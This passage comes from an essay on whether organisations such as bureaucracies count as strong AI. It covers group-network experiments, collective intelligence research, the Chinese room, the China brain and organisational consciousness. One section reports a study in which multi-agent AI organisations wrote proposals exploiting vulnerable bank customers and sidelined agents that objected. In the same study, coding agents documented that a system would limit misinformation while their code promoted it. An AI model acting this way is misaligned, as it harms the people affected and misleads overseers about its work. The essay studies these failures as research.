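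Having fewer channels helped the students coordinate, and the comparison between the circle and the chain shows this best. The circle groups could have ignored one of their channels and worked exactly like a chain, yet even at their best they used far more messages. They never settled on a consistent method, and mostly sent messages until somebody could work out the answer. The wheel groups usually had a fixed routine by the fourth or fifth problem, because the outer students had only one person to write to.

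The structure also determined who led. In the wheel groups, all 23 students who thought their group had a leader named the person at the centre, who was there because of seating rather than talent. In the circle groups, only 13 students named a leader, and their choices were spread over all the positions.

Relying on one person is risky, though. One wheel group did very badly on the early problems because the student at the centre mistook the others' information for answers and passed it on. The circle groups made more errors but corrected 61% of them, a higher proportion than in any other network.

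Leavitt tested only five groups per network, and he thought ordinary trial times varied too much to show which network was generally faster. The task was also very easy. When the psychologist Marvin Shaw later used harder problems, such as arithmetic, the more equal networks tended to be faster, because the person at the centre of a wheel had too much to do. So structure affects performance, but the best structure depends on the task.

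### A general intelligence for groups

Strong AI in the ability sense has to handle many kinds of problems, so we also want to know whether a group that does well at one task does well at others. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others. Psychologists attribute this to a general factor, *g*, which typically accounts for 30% to 50% of the variation in people's scores. They identify it using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores.

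*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) applied the same method to groups. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. One factor, called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next factor accounted for 18%. In a second study of 152 groups with two to five members, the figures were 44% and 20%.

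They then checked whether *c* predicted performance on a new task. In the first study, each group played draughts against a computer. A group's *c* score correlated with its result at 0.52, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The members' average intelligence correlated with the result at only 0.18, too low to be statistically significant in a sample of that size.

The second study used an architectural design task. Among 63 people who did it alone, intelligence correlated with performance at 0.33. Among groups, the correlation between members' average intelligence and group performance was only 0.18, again not significant. Something about working together apparently made individual ability matter less.

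Woolley and colleagues found that groups with high *c* scores tended to have members who were better at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, more equal turn-taking in conversation, and a larger share of women. The link with the share of women seemed to arise mostly because the women scored higher on the emotion-reading test. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*.

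### How much members' ability explains

In the two studies combined, *c* had a correlation of 0.15 with the average intelligence of a group's members and 0.19 with that of its most intelligent member. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures accounted for about 2% and 4% of the variation in *c*. On this evidence, a group's intelligence has surprisingly little to do with its members'.

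Crede and Howardson (2017) disputed this in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*. They reanalysed six samples and concluded that the data did not support a general factor that explains much of how groups perform across a wide range of tasks. Members of the original team defended their own conclusion in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018).

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that members' IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups' scores. *High-performing teams*, which cites their work, found no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking, reading emotions or the proportion of women. It did find a moderate link with conscientiousness, a trait of individual members.

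Two meta-analyses appeared in 2021. The more favourable one, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How the members collaborated predicted this factor best, followed by their individual skill and then the group's composition. Woolley co-wrote both this paper and *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2025), which reanalysed the same data and favoured a model with three factors in a hierarchy.

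Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, were more sceptical. They found that *c* correlated at 0.26 with performance on separate tasks, while members' average IQ correlated at only 0.06 in the five samples that allowed a comparison. That seems to favour *c*, but they also noted that three earlier meta-analyses of group performance had found an average correlation of 0.28 for members' IQ. Woolley's team had reproduced the factor in every attempt, but all independent attempts had failed at least in part. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect the relevant correlations reliably.

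Estimates of how much members' ability explains therefore run from 2% to 80%, partly because randomly formed groups don't differ much in average ability. If individual IQs have a standard deviation of 15, the averages of groups of three have a standard deviation of only about 9, so other influences can easily hide the effect. I would not rely on *c* as evidence that groups have an intelligence independent of their members'. But a correlation of 0.28 means that members' IQ accounts for only about 8% of the variation in group performance, so other causes could explain much of the rest.

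Structure may not be one of the main influences on how well a group thinks. The researchers mostly observed how members behaved and did not assign them different rules. Equal turn-taking might help a group think, or it might result from having several members with something useful to say. These groups were also much less organised than a benefits office, since a few people working together for an afternoon have no files and hardly any fixed roles.

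### One model, alone and in an organisation

Researchers can run exact copies of the same AI model in different arrangements, which they can't do with people. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They define an AI organisation as several AI agents that have different roles, communicate with one another and work towards a common goal. Each agent is a language model with instructions that describe its role.

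Ten of the twelve tasks were for a consultancy whose client asked for a business plan. Agents working as managers, specialists or interns emailed the contacts on their lists, and one agent, the communication director, wrote the final proposal. Each task drew on a real case in which an American regulator had taken action against a company or person. In one task, a bank wanted to increase its lending profits by 25%, and its data showed that it made the most money from poor and minority customers who kept extending their loans. The study compared this group of agents with a single agent that received a list of the same roles and simulated a discussion among them before writing its proposal.

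Several AI models then graded every proposal from 1 to 7, once for business value and once for ethics. The ethics criteria came from the constitution that Anthropic, where most of the team worked, had published to describe how its Claude models should behave. A low ethics score therefore means a proposal departed from those standards.

In the other two tasks, a project manager divided up a programming job and coding agents wrote the parts. One program had to recommend news articles that would attract many views, using data in which false stories tended to be more popular. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The scores came from running the finished programs, so they didn't depend on an AI grader.

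With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. Over the ten consultancy tasks, they scored 2.92 points lower on the seven-point ethics scale. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal usually got full marks for ethics, but this explained only about 22% of the gap. When Shen and colleagues removed all the refusals, the organisations still scored 2.27 points lower.

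In the banking task, for instance, one agent working alone refused to target vulnerable customers and suggested financial education and fairer loans. It scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics. One organisation proposed finding customers in postcodes where household incomes were below $45,000, and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

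### How the organisations lost their scruples

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out what had gone wrong. One cause was the division of work. Agents with broad roles often raised ethical concerns, but agents that only had to search the web or project revenues did their part without considering the ethics. An agent working alone was given the whole problem and always discussed the ethics.

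The other cause was poor coordination. When some agents objected or refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and sent their work to more cooperative colleagues. The communication director therefore received material mostly from agents willing to go ahead. Sometimes an agent noticed a problem but only added a caveat, apparently because its training to be helpful made it reluctant to refuse a colleague.

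The programmers tended to approve each other's work too easily. In one run of the news task, one agent wrote in the documentation that the system would limit misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. Of the 50 articles the organisation's system recommended, 88% contained misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. Both exceeded the 5% limit set in the instructions.

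This resembles Merton's displacement of goals, but unlike Merton's officials, the coding agents had no careers to protect. Dividing the task was enough to make them neglect its purpose.

The kind of structure made little difference. The team sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with structures that were hierarchical, centered on a hub, flat or random. Hierarchies and hubs scored slightly lower on both business and ethics, but changing the structure did not remove the gap. The shape of the network mattered a great deal in Leavitt's experiment, but here the most important factor seems to have been whether one agent could see the whole problem.

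### Other models and the graders

The results were less consistent for the other four models. With Claude Opus 4.5, a later version, the gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings. The table gives the difference in ethics score between organisations and single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
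| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

In the consultancy, the organisations' advantage on business goals also shrank, from 0.550 to 0.062. In the news task, the newer model behaved better both alone and in organisations, so the gap between the two stayed the same.

Shen and colleagues report large gaps for Claude Sonnet 4 as well, especially when the instructions told agents to ignore ethics. With ordinary instructions, its organisations did about as well on business goals as single agents. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got low ethics scores in both arrangements, and a single agent was at least as effective as an organisation. GPT-5-mini was often worse at business in an organisation, because the organisations relied on email and its agents failed to send emails or formatted them wrongly.

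AI graders may also score cautious language too highly. To check this, the team had people rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out, without telling them which system wrote each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave organisations 0.38 and single agents 0.72, while the AI graders gave 0.42 and 0.85. People also saw a gap, though a less consistent one, and their scores correlated only moderately with the graders' (0.57). Each proposal had just one human rater, who was not an expert in ethics.

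The business scores are more doubtful, because the human raters did not check them. The graders also had instructions to mark down proposals that moved to a "more ethical" problem than the one the client had posed, and to reward cutting costs as much as possible and getting results within three months. An agent that acted on ethical concerns would therefore lose marks, so some of the organisations' advantage may reflect greater willingness to do what the client asked rather than greater skill. Organisations with many agents presumably also did more work on each proposal than a single agent, which may explain part of their advantage.

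### When the calls go to an AI

In Shen and colleagues' consultancies, procedures call a copy of Claude when they require a judgement. Both the rules and the members that follow them are artificial, so the objection about human black boxes doesn't apply.

The objection still applies in a different form, because the consultancy's intelligence may come from Claude. If one copy of Claude could do the job just as well, we should credit the model rather than the organisation. The question is then whether the strong AI is the model or the organisation built from it, both of which are artificial. None of this makes a carmaker with human employees any more artificial.

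The most impressive recent case is hard to assess for this reason. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours of work, or about a hundred years for one agent working without a break.

The structure may have contributed a lot or very little. If the agents mostly made separate attempts and one succeeded, the organisation was choosing the best of many ideas on a large scale. This works unusually well in mathematics because a computer can check a finished proof, so the organisation doesn't need a wise judge. If the agents divided the proof into parts, built on each other's partial results and abandoned approaches that others had refuted, the structure contributed much more.

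OpenAI could test what the organisation added by giving 10,000 isolated copies of the same model the same 88 hours, and by letting a single copy with good notes work for as many hours as all of them combined. If either did as well, the organisation would have saved time at most. The number of agents and the hours they took don't show whether it did more than that.

### Collective intelligence and collective stupidity

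Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect structure to matter more and more. They argue that intelligence has always been social, and that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as language, writing, law and bureaucracy, rather than from better individual brains. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, and write that the accounting system "was functionally more intelligent than he was".

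They find the same pattern inside single AI models. Evans and Agüera y Arcas worked on an earlier study of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering. It found that these models do better on hard problems partly because they simulate a debate between different points of view, though nobody trained them to. The three, who all have positions at Google, therefore think the way to more powerful AI is to build better societies of agents, with institutions like those of human societies.

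The network scientist Petter Holme, who admires Evans's work, replied in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, that groups also produce collective stupidity and that science gets diminishing returns from growing effort. Holme suggested that collective intelligence may have brought us to our present knowledge, but that collective stupidity might now balance it, in which case societies of AI agents would get stuck where we are. Holme recommended finding out whether this is true before building further, and relying less on analogies with human society, since AI may not continue to resemble it. Holme was also wary of promises from people with a vested interest in the technology.

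The scribe is a weaker example than it looks. The accounts let a city keep track of far more grain than anyone could remember, but they could do nothing else, and they stopped when the scribes stopped working. Like a pocket calculator, the system lacked the range that strong AI requires. The evidence from reasoning models is better, because the improvement is on hard problems. It also suggests that one model can get some of the benefits of a group by holding the debate by itself.

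Shen and colleagues' experiment gives some support to both sides. Their organisations often served the client's stated goal better than a single agent did, as Evans and colleagues would hope. But the news recommender promoted the articles it was meant to limit, which is a fair example of what Holme calls collective stupidity. The model was less prone to this mistake when it worked alone.

Evans and colleagues also claim that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill a role. They say a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. In the consultancy, replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 kept the roles the same but removed about nine-tenths of the ethics gap. The replacement made far more difference than any of the 90 ways of arranging the old members.

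## Could an organisation understand anything or be conscious?

An organisation could outperform all its members and still have no mind. Strong AI in Searle's sense requires a mind, and his Chinese room argument is meant to show that a system can give perfect answers without understanding anything.

### The Chinese room

Searle had in mind a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one, a man orders a hamburger, gets one that is burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The program could say that he didn't eat it, although the story never says so, because it had general information about restaurants. Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand:

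1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, is alone in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing.
2. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first batch purely by their shapes.
3. They pass in a third batch, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, the batches are background information, a story and some questions, and he is handing back answers.
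5. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's.

Searle still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. If the people outside also give him stories in English, he answers questions about them equally well, and he does understand those stories. In the Chinese case he has everything that a computer running Schank's program has, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

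The most common response, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the files and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He answers that he could memorise the rules and files, do the work in his head and leave the room. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender might say that he now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that if processing information by a program were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too.

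Searle is right that the systems reply gives no independent reason to think the system understands. But in his own answer he assumes that he would notice any understanding inside him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosopher David Cole questioned similar intuitions by imagining that each of his neurons was conscious. If the neurons thought only in Chinese, they would find it implausible that together they produced someone who understood English.

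### An office with one clerk

The Chinese room is a bureaucracy with a single clerk, who applies written rules to files without knowing what they are about. Anatoly Mickevich's 1961 Soviet short story "The Game" describes a larger one, in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing on the results. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. If the stadium understood Portuguese, the understanding would have to come from the procedure, as strong AI in Searle's sense requires.

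In most offices, though, the staff understand much of what they handle. The benefits office's doctor knows what pain is, and its clerks know what it means to be short of rent. The office's files therefore mean something to people inside it, so one of Searle's complaints about computers doesn't apply to it, that their symbols mean something only to the people who program and use them.

But we can also apply Searle's memorising test to the office. Suppose one gifted official learns the clerks' rules, the doctor's medicine and the lawyers' law, and does every job alone. Unlike Searle in the room, this official would understand the applications, but that understanding would come from knowing about illness and law, not from following the office's procedure. Strong AI in Searle's sense says that the right program is enough for understanding, so the staff's understanding makes the office a worse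 example of it.

A weaker claim is that the office understands things no single member does. A clerk may know the applicant's income, a doctor may know her illness, and a lawyer may know the relevant precedent. The office combines these facts to reach the right decision. If understanding means using information appropriately, the office understands her case. But Schank's program also used information appropriately, and Searle meant something more by understanding.

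### A nation acting as a brain

Searle's target was part of a broader theory called functionalism, which defines a mental state by the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. Pain, for example, is whatever state is typically caused by injury and leads to distress and attempts to escape. An alien without neurons could therefore be in pain, and it seems an organisation could too. In 1974 Lawrence Davis described a giant robot whose inner parts were telephone lines and offices full of people. If functionalism is true, the robot could feel real pain because of what Dennett called the "businesslike activities of these bureaucratic teams".

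The most famous version comes from Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). Block starts with a table that specifies, for each of your possible inner states and each input, what you do and which state you enter next. A crowd of little men inside a robot's head carry out the table. For example, one man acts only if a card on the wall reads "G" and light 17 comes on. He then presses button 191 and changes the card to "M". Block then replaces the little men with the billion people of China, who use two-way radios to control an artificial body for an hour, while satellites display the current letter.

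Functionalism implies that the nation and its artificial body now have your mental states, because they have your functional organisation. Block doubts that there is anything it is like to be this system, in the way that there is something it is like to taste coffee or have a headache. If he is right, functionalism attributes minds to things that lack them.

One functionalist reply is that the system would be too slow to hold a conversation. Block answers that slowness does not rule out a mind, since we might meet intelligent beings whose conversations we could follow only with time-lapse photography.

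Another reply is that our intuitions are unreliable, since a brain doesn't look capable of producing experience either. Block accepts this but points out that we know from our own case that brains can produce experience, while we have no such knowledge about nations. The artificial body's screams are also poor evidence of pain, because the designers built the system to imitate someone who screams.

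According to *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987), Paul and Patricia Churchland objected to the numbers in the Chinese nation argument, calculating that it would take at least $10^{30{,}000{,}000}$ little men to represent a mind adequately. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so intuitions about a billion people may be a poor guide to it.

In "Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia" (1995), David Chalmers considered replacing a person's neurons one at a time with parts that do the same job. If the final system had no experience, either experience would vanish with a single replacement, or it would fade while the person sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers thought both implausible. A more cautious functionalist can accept Block's verdict. As *China brain* explains, Gualtiero Piccinini ties mental states to particular kinds of physical mechanism,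 and people passing radio messages may not be the right kind.

Even if Block is wrong, it doesn't follow that any real organisation has a mind. The imaginary nation would have one because it exactly duplicates a person's functional organisation, which no real company does. To show that a real organisation is conscious, we would need an argument that doesn't rely on duplication.

### Whether the United States is conscious

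Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, offers one. Its main steps are:

1. If materialism is true, you are conscious because the matter in you is organised in the right way.
2. Rabbits are conscious.
3. Intelligent aliens who behaved much as we do would be conscious, even if their bodies worked very differently.
4. The bodies of such aliens could consist of separate pieces or of smaller animals, so neither feature rules out consciousness.
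5. If rabbits are clever enough to be conscious, a group doesn't need to be very clever either.
6. The United States has the features that materialists usually think matter, at least as much as a rabbit does.

Schwitzgebel supports the fourth step with two imaginary species. Supersquids keep most of their brains in a thousand detachable limbs, which exchange light signals and continue to think as one when separated. Antheads look like woolly mammoths, but their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. Antheads love Shakespeare, although none of the insects knows who he was.

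The sixth step begins by roughly comparing the connections within a human brain with those among people in the United States. A brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with about $10^3$ connections each, or $10^{14}$ in all. The United States has about $3 \times 10^8$ people, with about $10^8$ light-sensitive cells in each eye. If other people's actions cause even one three-hundredth of what those cells register, the total is again about $10^{14}$. Schwitzgebel grants that the amount of information exchanged is not enough, since a huge download presumably isn't conscious. But the country also pursues goals, responds to threats, counts its population through the Census Bureau and announces its positions to other countries.

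Schwitzgebel asks whether ExxonMobil would be conscious too, and doesn't know. The same calculation gives a company of 10,000 people about $3 \times 10^9$ connections. A mouse has just under $10^8$ neurons, so with a thousand connections each it would have about thirty times as many connections as the company. On this measure, the case for a company being conscious is much weaker than the case for a country.

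The fifth step seems the most doubtful. We think rabbits are conscious partly because their brains resemble ours, and we think the aliens are conscious because they talk and philosophise as we do. Schwitzgebel imagines a species as simple as a rabbit and as strangely built as a supersquid, and says the same reasoning applies to it. But that species would neither have a brain like ours nor talk as we do. The United States does issue statements, but people write all of them.

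Several philosophers have proposed conditions for consciousness that the United States would fail to meet. Andy Clark has argued that human consciousness depends on neurons firing in very precise synchrony, which nothing in a country matches. Schwitzgebel replies that we would not deny consciousness to aliens merely because their thoughts took hours to cross their bodies. Dennett thinks calling a country conscious is more misleading than false, because a country is so unlike a person. Schwitzgebel answers that we need not assume that a country's anger feels like ours.

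Fred Dretske objected that a country's representations get their meaning from the people who use them, just as a column of mercury represents temperature only because we use it as a thermometer. Schwitzgebel replies that these people are parts of the country, not outside users, just as the insects inside an anthead are parts of the anthead. This is a good answer to Dretske, and it also applies to the benefits office's files.

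Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, that the United States may lack consciousness because its abilities come mostly from its people and only slightly from how they are connected. If a creature had two little people inside it who talked over every decision, it would seem natural to say that there were two minds, not three. Schwitzgebel answers that a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may also come mostly from one subsystem, which passes its results to the rest of the brain. However, a rabbit's visual system can do little except see, while any American adult is far more intelligent than the small mammal to which Schwitzgebel compares the country. Chalmers's suggestion is the most damaging objection for organisations, because they depend on their people's judgement for most of their difficult work.

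Other critics want to rule out conscious wholes with conscious parts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam stipulated that nothing that feels pain can consist of parts that feel pain, which rules out a swarm of bees as a single thing that feels pain. Block's counterexample is a race of people smaller than electrons who fly tiny spaceships in formations that imitate ordinary matter. If you ate food made of this matter for a few years, you would consist mostly of spaceships, but you would presumably still feel pain.

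François Kammerer proposed a narrower rule in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). It denies consciousness to a group only when the group's conscious members stand in a certain functional relation to the whole. Schwitzgebel objected in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the rule seems ad hoc, may not exclude all real groups, and makes a group's consciousness depend oddly on details inside its members.

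A materialist could also insist that consciousness requires neurons, or something with the same causal powers. This is roughly Searle's view. He allows that Martians made of different materials might have minds, but leaves it to science to discover which materials can produce them. Schwitzgebel objects that this only raises the question of what is special about neurons. The objection is fair, but not knowing what is special about neurons is no reason to think that a country has it too. Schwitzgebel is also unsure whether to treat his argument as showing that the United States is conscious, as a challenge to materialists to explain why it isn't, or as a warning against general theories of consciousness.

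### Agents without experience

List, a leading defender of the view that groups can be agents, thinks they are probably not conscious. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) distinguishes awareness from experience. A system is aware of something if it represents that thing explicitly and can use and report the information. Groups can be aware in this sense, and they can even do something like sleep. When List's university closes for a holiday, it stops responding to most things but "wakes up" if the press uncovers a scandal. Experience is what it feels like to be something, and a system can be an agent without it.

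To find out whether groups have experience, we need a principle that connects experience to how a system works. Global workspace theory, for example, associates consciousness with a central exchange that collects information from specialised parts and broadcasts it to all of them. A company could have such an exchange. But List thinks this theory may explain only awareness, and prefers the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. Under this theory, a system is conscious to the degree that its parts affect one another as a single whole.

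To measure this, we divide the system into two groups of parts, $A$ and $B$, and ask how much $A$'s next state depends on $B$. We fix the present state of $A$, set $B$ at random, and see how unpredictable $A$'s next state becomes:

$$\mathrm{EI}(B \to A) = H(Y_A \mid X_A)$$

Here $X_A$ is the present state of $A$, $Y_A$ is its next state, and $H$ is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. We do the same in the other direction and add the results. We then find the division where this sum is smallest relative to the size of the smaller group. The sum for that division is the system's integrated information, $\Phi$ (phi). This version of the measure is simplified, but List thinks it is enough for the argument.

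Suppose two clerks each have a lamp. If each clerk switches their own lamp on and off, neither lamp depends on the other and $\Phi$ is 0. If each clerk instead copies the other's last setting, randomising one lamp makes the other's next state a coin toss. That is 1 bit in each direction, so $\Phi$ is 2. But if a thousand such pairs work side by side, we can split the office into two groups of pairs without cutting any connection, so $\Phi$ for the whole office is 0. Adding people doesn't increase $\Phi$ unless they are connected in the right way.

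Some evidence supports the theory. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but seems to contribute nothing to consciousness, and its parts appear to be less integrated. When researchers stimulate the cortex with magnetic pulses, the response is widespread and complex in conscious people, but local or uniform in people who are in deep sleep or under anaesthesia.

List gives three reasons to expect a low $\Phi$ in organisations. Organisations divide into fairly self-contained departments. If some of a board's directors behaved randomly, the others would still act sensibly. And people do much of the information processing inside their own heads, as Chalmers suggested. The benefits office fits this account well, because a claim passes from clerk to doctor to payment, and systems in which information flows only one way have a $\Phi$ close to zero. Appeals add only a weak loop.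 List concludes that an organisation's $\Phi$ would be far below that of a mouse's brain.

The theory also contains an exclusion postulate, under which only the level with the highest $\Phi$ is conscious when one system is nested inside another. A human brain is probably more integrated than any company. As long as it is, the employees' consciousness rules out the company's, even if the company's $\Phi$ is substantial.

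Schwitzgebel thinks this postulate has absurd consequences. If an election had enough voters and ballot questions, the electorate might become more integrated than a brain. One more postal vote could then make every voter lose consciousness, even though they would all go on talking and behaving as before. This is a good reason to doubt the postulate, but List's argument from low $\Phi$ doesn't depend on the postulate.

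That argument is an estimate, because nobody has calculated $\Phi$ for a real organisation. *What it might be like to be a group agent* replies that groups could in principle be integrated enough for consciousness, though their experience would probably differ greatly from ours. List accepts this possibility in science fiction but not in typical organisations. The theory is also controversial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a system that would only perform mechanical calculations yet have a very high $\Phi$. List answers that a high $\Phi$ may be necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, and that this is enough to exclude organisations.

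Organisations made of AI agents are a harder case, because their members may have no consciousness that could exclude the group's. But $\Phi$ belongs to physical systems, so we would have to examine the chips the agents run on, not the emails they send. Philosophers now discuss AI and collective agency together. At *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a University of Oxford workshop in July 2025, Justin Tiehen and Ariela Tubert spoke on AI consciousness and collective agency, and Kendy Hess gave a talk entitled "Humans in the Noose: Organizational Structure as AI Technology". Hess and Gunnar Björnsson had earlier suggested that corporations might have several functional properties often associated with consciousness.

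### Team spirit as self-awareness

ialdabaoth suggested that team spirit might be a bureaucracy's self-awareness, even if members only project it onto the group. A person's self-awareness, ialdabaoth argued in the comments on *Using existing Strong AIs as case studies*, might likewise be "a mere consequence of synapse patterns". Members know what team spirit feels like from the inside, but it could still be part of a process that generates consciousness in the group. Another reader compared this to arguing "You can't prove it's not!"

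ialdabaoth is right that loyal feelings could, in principle, do for an organisation what synapses do for a person. But members of a choir or a regiment would feel the same loyalty whether or not the group felt anything, so their feelings are no evidence either way. Onlookers' opinions don't help much either. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found that people readily attribute intentions to groups but not feelings, while a later study suggested that this reluctance varies between cultures.

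We could test an organisation for self-awareness in List's functional sense. Suppose an auditor publishes figures about a benefits office that loses half its appeals, without naming it. If the office recognises itself in the figures and changes its procedures, it has passed something like the mirror test. But an office could pass or fail this test regardless of its staff's morale or team spirit.

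Experience is much harder to detect. With people, we rely heavily on what they tell us, but when a company announces that it is proud of its history, the obvious explanation is that someone in the press office chose those words. We could try an equivalent of the magnetic pulse, such as sending one department a false report and tracing the effects. A complex response throughout the organisation would be more like a conscious brain's response than an identical memo to everyone would. But researchers trust the pulse because they have checked it against people who could say whether they had been conscious. We can't do that check with an organisation, because any answer would come from a conscious employee.

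## Does anything depend on whether organisations are called AI?

Two people could agree about everything a benefits office does, and about who does its thinking, but still disagree about whether it is a strong AI. In that case, they may disagree only about what "strong AI" means.

### Verbal disputes and disguised queries

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when the parties agree on the relevant facts and differ only over the language that describes them. The best-known example comes from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, so that the trunk stays between them. People who disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel can settle the dispute by separating two meanings of "going round". He does if it means being to the north of the squirrel, then the east, the south and the west, but not if it means being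 in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it.

It is often hard to say exactly what each side means by a word, so Chalmers suggests a test that doesn't require definitions:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without that word on which the parties still disagree, and which is part of what they were arguing about.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about the facts. If there isn't, it is probably verbal.

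Two people arguing about whether a defendant is a murderer may still disagree about whether he used the knife after we ban the word "murderer". But if they are arguing about whether Pluto is a planet, banning "planet" may show that they agree on everything else. The test can fail when a word expresses a concept so basic that no other words can replace it. If a language's only moral word were "good", banning it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement.

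Yudkowsky's *Disguised Queries* explains why people care about such words. Workers in an imaginary factory sort blue, furry, egg-shaped objects called bleggs from smooth red cubes called rubes. About 98% of bleggs contain vanadium, and the other 2% contain palladium, as rubes do. Nearly all bleggs also glow in the dark. Suppose a worker finds an object that looks like a blegg but contains palladium. It belongs in the rube bin, because the factory sorts objects for their metal, but it will probably glow like a blegg. Once the worker knows both facts, asking whether the object is really a blegg is pointless, because that question was only a stand-in for one about metal or glowing.

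We can apply Chalmers's test to the argument over the 2012 post. He suggests replacing a disputed word with two new ones, one for each side's meaning. Here, "strong AI-1" would mean a man-made system that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person can, with or without people inside it, and "strong AI-2" would mean one that does so without any people doing its thinking. ialdabaoth and the critics could agree that a large carmaker is a strong AI-1 but not a strong AI-2, so much of their dispute is verbal. Even without the word "AI", they would still disagree about whether bureaucracies pursue ends of their own in ways that harm their members, and about how little a bureaucracy could do without its staff's intelligence.

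This test is harder to apply to Searle's sense of strong AI. Searle and a functionalist could agree about every rule and file in an office and still disagree about whether the office understands anything. If we ban "understand", "mind" and "conscious", they may be unable to say what they disagree about. That could mean the dispute is verbal, but "conscious" is also a good candidate for a word that no other words can replace.

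### Organisations as case studies

In *Using existing Strong AIs as case studies*, ialdabaoth used the label to support a research programme. ialdabaoth wanted people to study bureaucracies systematically before debating in detail how to design AI with particular goals. The next step would be finding ways to "program" bureaucracies, or communicate with them directly, so that their staff and the public could steer them.

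A commenter asked what a second example of intelligence would teach us about its general laws, and pointed out that management and organisational psychology already study how to design bureaucracies. Another mentioned Peter Senge, who developed the idea of a "learning organisation". Half a century earlier, Cyert and March had written a program that predicted a department store's prices, without needing to call the store an AI. AI designers may still have something to learn from this research, because they face a version of the principal-agent problem that economists have long studied in firms.

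The proposal made more sense in 2012 than it does now. No software could then handle a wide range of problems, so anyone studying general problem-solvers had to study people, animals or groups. Researchers can now study AI systems directly. Shen and colleagues, for instance, compared how the same model did on the same tasks when it worked alone and in a team, and nobody can run that comparison on a ministry. Organisations still have one advantage as case studies, because they have left centuries of records of people delegating power and trying to keep control of it, while AI agents have a history of only a few years.

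### Supervising machines like junior officials

Danzig draws practical lessons from grouping machines with bureaucracies and markets. Engineers usually test a machine against a specification, certify it, and then assume it will keep working unless it wears out. Organisations train and test junior officials too, but they also put them on probation, audit their work, and then widen their responsibilities or remove them. Danzig recommends treating intelligent machines the same way, because their behaviour will change and they will meet situations that the tests did not cover. A benefits office could start by letting a program decide only the simplest claims while an official checked a sample every week. If too many of the program's decisions were overturned on appeal, the office would take the work back.

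This is good advice whether or not organisations are called AI. It would apply equally to a newly qualified surgeon, and Danzig extends it to any intelligent system, "artificial" or "natural". How well it works for machines depends on how closely they resemble officials, and in one respect they don't. Probation shows a supervisor how an official behaves, but it also gives the official a reason to behave well. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that accountability relies on this. Officials respond to penalties because they value their time, rank and income. Taking work away from a faulty program protects applicants, but we have much less reason to expect that threatening to do so will improve the program's behaviour. A faulty program may also do more harm than a careless clerk, because it may be running in every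 office.

Danzig also uses experience with bureaucracies and markets to work out who needs to understand a machine's reasoning. An applicant for benefits mainly wants the office to understand her, and may not care how it works. A driver can use an automatic gearbox without knowing what is inside it. But an officer deciding whether to fire at an aircraft that a machine has identified as hostile needs to know how reliable the machine is and what it doesn't take into account. Inspectors need to understand the system most, because their job is to distrust it.

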